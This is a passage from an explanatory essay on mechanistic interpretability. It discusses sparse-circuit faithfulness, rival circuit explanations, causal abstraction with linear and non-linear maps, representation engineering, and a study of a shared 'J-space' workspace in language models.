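A search for the smallest circuit may find one that the full model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicated most of the reduction in circuit size, then gave the search a nonsense task, which was to continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. A circuit for choosing the correct pronoun needed about 10 nodes.

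In another test, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The search used only sentences whose two names differed in gender. A circuit can get all of these right by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name, but it will fail when both names have the same gender. Many of the circuits Drori found failed in this way, although the complete model was right about 81 per cent of the time. Some nodes also behaved differently in the circuit than in the complete model.

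These results count against the search method, not sparse training itself, as Drori acknowledges. The experiments also replaced missing activations with zeros. Using averages instead might have produced more faithful but larger circuits. Still, the sixteenfold figure needs to be confirmed with a stricter search.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) switched off one weight at a time, without choosing tasks in advance, and found where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when that weight mattered. They accepted the rule if using the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance, and using it only elsewhere recovered at most a quarter. A rule could apply to at most half of the text. They repeated the test on text the language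 model had not seen.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on varied text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on stories, because they have the same architecture, and their results differ by a factor of about six. But testing single weights inevitably puts dense models at a disadvantage, because they can spread one function over many weights that each have little effect. Even in the best sparse model, 85 per cent of the surviving weights had no reliable rule.

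### Making connections expensive

Training can penalise connections instead of fixing their number. Researchers give each neuron a position and add a penalty that grows with a weight's size and the distance it spans, so related neurons tend to end up near one another. Seet and colleagues cite experiments by Liu and colleagues, all on small tasks, in which a connection penalty made networks more modular and interpretable with only a slight loss of performance.

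In *gradient routing*, researchers decide which weights each kind of example may change. They might let texts about chemistry adjust only one group of neurons. In Jacobs and Jordan's system, competition determined this instead. Routing controls where the network learns from labelled examples, but other weights may still pick up the same knowledge from unlabelled ones.

Seet and colleagues want to change the hardware as well. They argue that graphics processors, which can exchange large amounts of information quickly, encourage densely connected networks. Hardware with slower communication would force designers to keep interactions local and make each node do more. Their examples of localised models come from statistics. A generalised additive model gives each input its own function and adds the results, while a decision tree tests one input at a time. On tabular data, boosted decision trees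 generally outperform neural networks, so separability need not reduce accuracy there. On images and language, where combinations of inputs matter more, neural networks do better. An additive model that allowed every interaction would no longer be simple, because even twenty inputs form 190 pairs and more than a million groups of all sizes.

No experiments have tested the proposal, so nobody knows yet how much more separable it would make networks or what drawbacks it would have. Three of the six kinds of hardware that Seet and colleagues compare are still speculative. The brain, their main precedent, already has slow connections and powerful nodes, yet they concede that it is hard to interpret. They attribute this to a mismatch between what biological neurons compute and the functions people use to describe things. Localised hardware could have the same problem, with complexity moving from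 the connections into the nodes.

### Is dense sharing useful or accidental?

Sparse training shows that decomposable solutions exist for at least some tasks. For example, a network can close a string correctly without spreading its representation of the quotation mark type over hundreds of neurons. The evidence is much weaker for complicated abilities. Gao and colleagues could not scale their models beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping them interpretable, and Barez and colleagues still list this as a challenge. In the circuits for harder tasks, some concepts were also spread over several nodes that had other functions.

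If dense sharing were only an accident, a good method of removing it should require little extra computation. Weight-sparse models currently need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. But much of the extra computation is due to current chips and doesn't show that sharing is useful. These chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, so they usually perform the multiplications by zero anyway. Gao and colleagues argue that even specially designed chips could not remove this disadvantage completely, because any connection might be needed and each takes up space on the chip.

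The amount of training data is a better guide because it doesn't depend on the speed of the chip. The ParityTransformer used 20 billion tokens, compared with 3 billion for the ordinary model, which suggests that the bottleneck made learning harder as well as slower. The difficulty could still come from this particular design or its training procedure.

Sharing neurons between features also seems to be partly a way of saving space. Mack and colleagues cite theoretical results suggesting that a dense MLP with *d* dimensions can compute up to roughly d² features. With 1,000 dimensions, that is about a million features, which would need a million neurons if each had its own. Experiments with sparse models fit this account. When Gao and colleagues made a network wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both its predictions and its interpretability improved.

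However, some of its effects are harmful. A 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, examined the effective connections between parts of an ordinary trained transformer. At every connection strength, some connections improved the model's predictions and others made them worse. Training might have removed the harmful ones if it could have adjusted each connection separately. Sharing may therefore benefit a network overall even though some individual connections do damage.

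### What sparse models reveal about ordinary ones

Finding a circuit in a sparse model doesn't show that a dense model contains the same circuit, since networks can learn different algorithms for the same task. But the two kinds of model are alike in some ways. Gao and colleagues found that both predicted many of the same tokens poorly, and the correlation was about as strong as between two dense models that started from different random weights.

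They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* that translated activations between them at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one, and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used models with only four layers. They show that parts of the sparse model can be used to control the dense one, but not that the dense model divides its work in the same way, because the sparse model had learned to imitate the dense model's activations.

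The bracket-counting mistake is better evidence. Gao and colleagues predicted from a sparse circuit that long lists would cause errors. Dense models of similar ability made the same errors, even though they had not been trained to imitate the sparse one. Another algorithm might also fail on long lists, so this doesn't prove that the dense models compute an average. But it shows that studying a sparse model can reveal a weakness in ordinary models that researchers might not have thought to test.

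## Is there one correct decomposition, and must explanation start from the parts?

Researchers have divided neural networks into neurons, directions, attention heads and pieces of weight matrices. Sharkey and colleagues describe the goal as "carving neural networks at their joints", which suggests that a network has natural divisions that researchers have to find.

Williams and colleagues object that this assumes a single natural division, whatever a researcher wants to explain. Biologists, who study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, don't usually assume this. What one biologist treats as a simple part may be a whole mechanism to another, and neither level is more real than the other. For example, a nerve cell's firing is a single step in an explanation of a reflex, but the firing can itself be explained by parts that include channels in the cell's membrane.

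Williams and colleagues therefore favour *explanatory pluralism*, the view that scientists often need several models of the same system for different purposes. They judge a decomposition by how well it helps scientists understand, predict and control the system. Someone who wants to control a model's outputs may need different parts from someone who wants to detect deception. On this view, feature splitting does not necessarily mean that researchers have missed the true features.

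### What pluralism rules out

If usefulness is the only test, pluralism might seem to allow any division at all, including Craver's dicing of a system into cubes. The layer that stores a + b in one neuron and a − b in the other shows why it doesn't. When a = 3 and b = 1, the activations are (4, 2). A researcher can describe them exactly using the two neurons, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), or an arbitrary pair of perpendicular directions such as (2, 1) and (1, −2). But suppose she wants to change *a* without changing *b*:

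| Change to the layer | New activations | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Add 1 to the first neuron | (5, 2) | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Add (1, 1) | (5, 3) | 4 | 1 |
| Add (2, 1) | (6, 3) | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Only the division into (1, 1) and (1, −1) gives separate control of *a* and *b*. If the next layer used their sum and difference instead, the neurons would be the better parts. Once the researcher has chosen what to explain or control, the network determines which divisions help.

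Pluralism is easiest to defend when two descriptions differ only in detail. In the exclusive-or network, the neuron h₁ counts how many inputs are on. It also shows whether any input is on, which is a less precise description but still true. A pluralist can accept both. But if two explanations give incompatible answers to the same question, serving different purposes does not make them both correct.

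### Many circuits in one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such conflicts. They borrow a term from statistics and call explanations *identifiable* when exactly one meets the criteria for a good explanation. They fixed both the behaviour and the kind of explanation, so that if several explanations met the criteria, they would be rivals. They then trained a network to compute exclusive or. It had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list every possible circuit.

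They tested two strategies. One starts with a location, by finding a circuit that gives the right answers by itself and then interpreting its neurons as logic gates. This produced 85 perfect circuits with 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit. The other starts with an algorithm and searches for groups of neurons whose states match its steps, using interventions to test the match. With just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

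Méloux and colleagues then trained networks of different sizes on various logic gates. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

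#### Where the rivals come from

Redundancy can produce rival circuits. Suppose a network computes exclusive or twice and adds the results:

y = [h₁ − 2h₂] + [ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)]

An output above 0.5 counts as 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | first pair of neurons | second pair of neurons | output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

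Either pair is a perfect circuit by itself. The first pair checks whether at least one input is on but not both, while the second checks whether x₁ is on without x₂ or x₂ without x₁. A researcher who found only one pair could correctly explain how that real part of the network works, but would be wrong to call that pair's method the only one the network uses.

The completeness test that Wang, Variengien and colleagues proposed would expose this mistake. But Méloux and colleagues counted circuits that gave the right answers without requiring them to be complete or minimal, so some of the 85 would probably fail a stricter test.

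The matches found by starting with an algorithm had already passed an intervention test, but some may conflict less than they seem to. If one layer computes a gate and the next copies it, a researcher can find the same gate in either layer. Such copying cannot explain why two different algorithms both matched the network.

Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network of fixed size on more gates at once, although the number did not change significantly beyond four gates. Some of the ambiguity may therefore come from spare capacity. Language models use their capacity for a huge number of tasks, which might leave less room for rival explanations, but the experiment tested at most six gates.

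Choosing the simplest explanation did not identify a single correct one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. They suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation meets a practical goal, citing physicists' use of both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. This comparison doesn't fit every case, because explanations of the redundant network based on different pairs make different predictions when one pair is disabled.

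### Causal abstraction

Intervening on a network can rule out some rival explanations that observing its ordinary runs cannot. *Causal abstraction* makes this precise by treating the proposed explanation as a small program with variables. A map specifies which activations correspond to which values of those variables. The explanation is correct if intervening on a variable in the program has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network.

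For example, two explanations fit all four ordinary runs of the original exclusive-or network, where y = h₁ − 2h₂. In the first, h₁ records whether any input is on, h₂ records whether both are, and the output is 1 if "any" is true and "both" is false. In the second, h₁ already holds the final answer, with an activation of 1 meaning yes and 0 or 2 meaning no. To test them, a researcher treats each explanation as a program, runs the network on a base input with h₁ taken from a run on another input, and makes the same replacement in each program.

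| Base input | Input that supplies h₁ | Network's output | Predicted by "any but not both" | Predicted by "h₁ holds the answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, which counts as 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | −1, which counts as 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second and third rows rule out the claim that h₁ holds the answer. A program's *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such replacements for which it predicts the network's answer. This accuracy is 100 per cent for "any but not both".

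More than one program can pass this test. One that uses the exact number of active inputs would pass, and would also predict the outputs of 2 and −1. Williams and colleagues think causal abstraction supports pluralism because it shows formally how detailed and simplified descriptions of one network can both be correct.

### When the map does the work

Few variables in a real network line up with separate neurons, so researchers usually apply a reversible map to a layer's activations and look for the variables in the result. Most use a linear map, which can only form weighted sums of the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

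Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, under fairly weak conditions, a suitable map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it, so passing the test would be almost no evidence of how the network works.

The exclusive-or network again provides a small example. Before the network has calculated anything, a researcher could relabel its inputs (x₁, x₂) as (x₁, s), where s is 1 if exactly one input is on. This loses no information, since x₁ and s together determine x₂. She could then claim that the input layer contains a variable, s, that holds the answer. To test this, she takes the input (0, 0) and changes s to 1 while keeping x₁ at 0. In the original labels, the input is now (0, 1), and the network outputs 1, as she predicted. Every other replacement also gives the output she predicts. Her claim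 passes the test, even though the relabelling computed exclusive or before the network's first neuron did anything. A linear map could not produce s, because no weighted sum of the two inputs equals exclusive or. It could isolate x₁ + x₂, the sum that both neurons use.

Sutter and colleagues' proof uses the same trick. If every input produces different activations in a layer, a complicated enough map can recover the input from them, calculate the algorithm's variables, and turn any change to those variables into activations that give the required output. The proof also requires that the possible inputs can be listed, that each layer has some activations that produce each output, that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and that the network performs the task.

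#### Matching an algorithm to an untrained model

The experiments show that researchers can learn such maps in practice. In one task, a three-layer network received two pairs of items and had to answer yes if the items matched within both pairs or within neither, and no otherwise. With linear maps, researchers found the variables for the two comparisons much harder to locate in the third layer than in earlier ones, but with non-linear maps they could locate them almost perfectly in every layer. A claim about where a network stores something can therefore depend on the kind of map the researcher allows.

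Sutter and colleagues also tested the indirect-object task on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the person giving the object was named first or second. Using non-linear maps, they matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights. Those models could not do the task at all, so the maps must have supplied the ability.

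#### Restrictions that restore content

One remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed that of the model. However, their accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. Linear maps can also miss variables that a network represents non-linearly.

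Another option is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. As training progressed, simpler maps became accurate enough, which suggests that the model was gradually learning to represent the variable. But Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

Testing on new inputs gives a clearer result. The non-linear map failed when the test sentences contained none of the names used to train it. It had evidently learned something about those names instead of a general variable for their order. Researchers could also train the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network, a control that Heap and colleagues used for sparse autoencoders.

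None of these restrictions guarantees a unique explanation, but together they allow a pluralist to reject some decompositions. A decomposition is supported if a simple map, fixed in advance, predicts the effects of interventions for inputs not used to find it, and does so much better than the same map does on a network that has learned nothing.

### Starting from the whole

Pluralists still expect researchers to divide the network into parts in some way. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that starting with neurons and circuits is a mistake. They regard modern AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak non-linear connections. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think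 AI researchers should likewise study higher-level patterns first.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a short explanation of a large model is probably impossible. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte. If the paragraph captured everything the model does, a much smaller model should be able to do the same. If it left out the rare cases, it would fail in the cases where they think the risks are often greatest.

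The argument from size is stronger for whole models than for particular tasks. One line of code could replace the transformer that learned modular addition, and a few equations explain its method. A long explanation can also be useful if people can study it one section at a time, as programmers do with the Linux kernel. But nobody has shown that a language model's behaviour as a whole divides into such sections.

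Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's track record. In one study, the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to share a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when researchers used different texts. In another, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding components for one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, but these components worked less well when the question's format changed slightly. Both results are good reasons to test an explanation on new kinds of text, though a better choice of parts might have passed those tests.

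#### Representation engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott propose *representation engineering*, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons. To study honesty, for example, researchers can compare a model's activations on honest and dishonest statements, find a direction that separates them, and strengthen or weaken activity along that direction. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that such methods have made models more honest and more resistant to attacks. They argue that safety researchers can make progress this way without a full account of the mechanism.

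As further support, they note that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. They conclude that studying how components are organised gives far more insight than studying them in isolation. But models could also keep their behaviour because backup components compensate or because information bypasses the missing layer through the residual stream. The finding shows that a single layer may not be necessary, but it doesn't show whether the layer's parts have distinct functions.

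Williams and colleagues reject the charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist, because mechanistic explanation doesn't require researchers to begin at the lowest level or treat it as the most important. A typical weather model, for example, divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. It explains the whole from its parts without representing individual molecules.

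A direction for honesty is also a part in this sense, because researchers can identify, measure and change it. They find it differently, by starting with a behaviour of the whole model and looking for a related internal pattern, without first explaining the neurons that make up the pattern. The direction may let them control the behaviour, but it does not show how the model determines what is true or why its output sometimes differs from that.

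### Marr's levels

One way to combine these approaches is to explain a network at several levels. Méloux and colleagues recommend considering a framework by Vilas and colleagues (2024), who draw on cognitive neuroscience and want researchers to build explanations at several levels and test them in several ways. The best-known levels in that field come from the neuroscientist David Marr. Applied to a network that adds numbers on a clock with 113 hours, they look like this:

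| Level | Question | Answer for modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute, and why? | The remainder after dividing a + b by 113, because training rewarded that answer |
| Algorithmic | What representations and steps does it use? | Points on circles, which it combines by the Clock or the Pizza method |
| Implementational | What carries out the steps? | Particular weights, neurons and attention heads |

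These levels help show what a disagreement is about. Two networks that use the Clock with different frequencies and neurons share an algorithm but differ in how they implement it. A Clock network and a Pizza network compute the same function by different algorithms. Causal abstraction tests the connection between the two lower levels by checking whether an algorithm's steps correspond to activations in the network.

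Research can begin at any level. Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers neglect what they could learn about mechanisms from careful studies of behaviour. For example, the Pizza method should have trouble when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. Finding such errors would be evidence that a network uses the Pizza method, even before anyone had looked at its neurons.

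A language model's computational level is much harder to describe. Training rewards the model for predicting the next token but doesn't specify which of its many abilities count as separate tasks. Researchers could list plausible tasks and find no parts that correspond to them, as van Gelder did when he compared Watt's governor with a computer program.

### A shared space in language models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) gives evidence about how a language model is organised as a whole. It builds on global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the human brain work separately, while a small amount of information becomes available to all of them at once. According to the theory, people can talk about this shared information and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Anthropic's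 Claude models.

They began with what a model is disposed to output. For each token in its vocabulary, they measured how a small change to a layer's activations would affect the score for that token, now or later in the text, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. If a small increase in one coordinate raised the score for "spider" by 0.3 times the increase in one text and 0.1 times in another, the average would be 0.2. The averages for all the coordinates form a direction for "spider". Averaging favours directions that make the model likely to output words for a concept in many contexts over those that do so in only one.

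Part of a layer's activations lies along these directions. Gurnee and colleagues approximate this part as a sum of the directions, usually with no more than 25 terms. The set of all such sums is the *J-space*, named after the Jacobian, the table of slopes used to calculate the directions. The J-space never accounted for more than a tenth of the variance in a layer's activations.

#### Replacing a spider with an ant

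To test whether the model reasons with these directions, Gurnee and colleagues gave it prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers "8" without mentioning a spider. When they swapped its activity along the "spider" direction for activity along the "ant" direction, it answered "6". Such swaps produced the predicted answer in 70 per cent of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

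Gurnee and colleagues tested whether other directions might have worked equally well. They found a representation of each unspoken concept by a different method and split it into the part inside the J-space and the part outside. The inside part carried only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but exchanging it changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials. Exchanging the much larger outside part did so in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when they also prevented any change to the concept's J-space activity. Most of the outside part's effect had therefore passed through the J-space.

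The same direction could also serve several purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But only 76 of 192 such replacements, tested on countries, months, animals and numbers, gave the predicted answer. Doubling the strength of the change raised this to 101. Countries worked best and numbers worked poorly, perhaps because the model doesn't represent small numbers along the directions for their names.

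#### Present but not always used

Changing a representation in the J-space affected only some of the tasks that depended on the same information. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish, even though the direction for "Spanish" was active in all these tasks.

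In another experiment, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires keeping track of each line's character count. The count did not appear in the J-space during this task, but it did when the researchers asked the model for the number, and changing it then changed the model's answer.

These results fit Burnston's contextualism better than atomism. The "Spanish" direction seems to represent the same thing throughout, but its effect on the model's behaviour depends on the task. A researcher who studied it only while the model was continuing a text might conclude that it did nothing.

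#### A replacement for parts, or larger parts?

The J-space is not a module in the usual sense, because it has no neurons of its own. Its directions run through the same units that carry everything else. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, contrast this with the brain, where they expect a workspace to depend on particular types of nerve cell. In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors add that Gurnee and colleagues found no evidence that the rest of the model consists of separate modules. If there are no such modules, it is less clear what the J-space would be connecting.

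Nevertheless, Gurnee and colleagues explain the model by decomposing it. They identify directions, swap one for another, and predict the result. Their approach is top-down because they chose the directions by their average effect on the whole model's output. The J-space is a larger part made up of many such directions, and its function can be understood only in relation to the processes that use it. It supports the claim that a network has parts with distinct functions, but gives little support to the idea that researchers can understand the whole by studying its parts in isolation.

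Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer. In his commentary, he distinguishes research on the variables a model uses from research on the algorithms that compute them, and places the new method firmly in the first category. The J-space shows that the model represents a spider on the way to answering "8". Researchers still need circuits to explain how the model gets from webs to a spider, and from a spider to eight legs.

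One finding comes closer to an explanation that doesn't rely on individual parts. According to Dehaene and Naccache, the model does moderately worse at arithmetic when it also has to hold an unrelated concept in mind. A limit on how much the J-space can hold might explain this. No single direction has such a limit, so holists could reasonably count it as a property of the whole system. But the limit might have a mechanistic explanation. Activity along one direction might, for example, interfere with the readout of others that overlap with it. In that case, concepts whose directions overlap more should disrupt the arithmetic more. If the amount of disruption depended only on how many concepts the model had to hold, the capacity of the whole space would be the better explanation.
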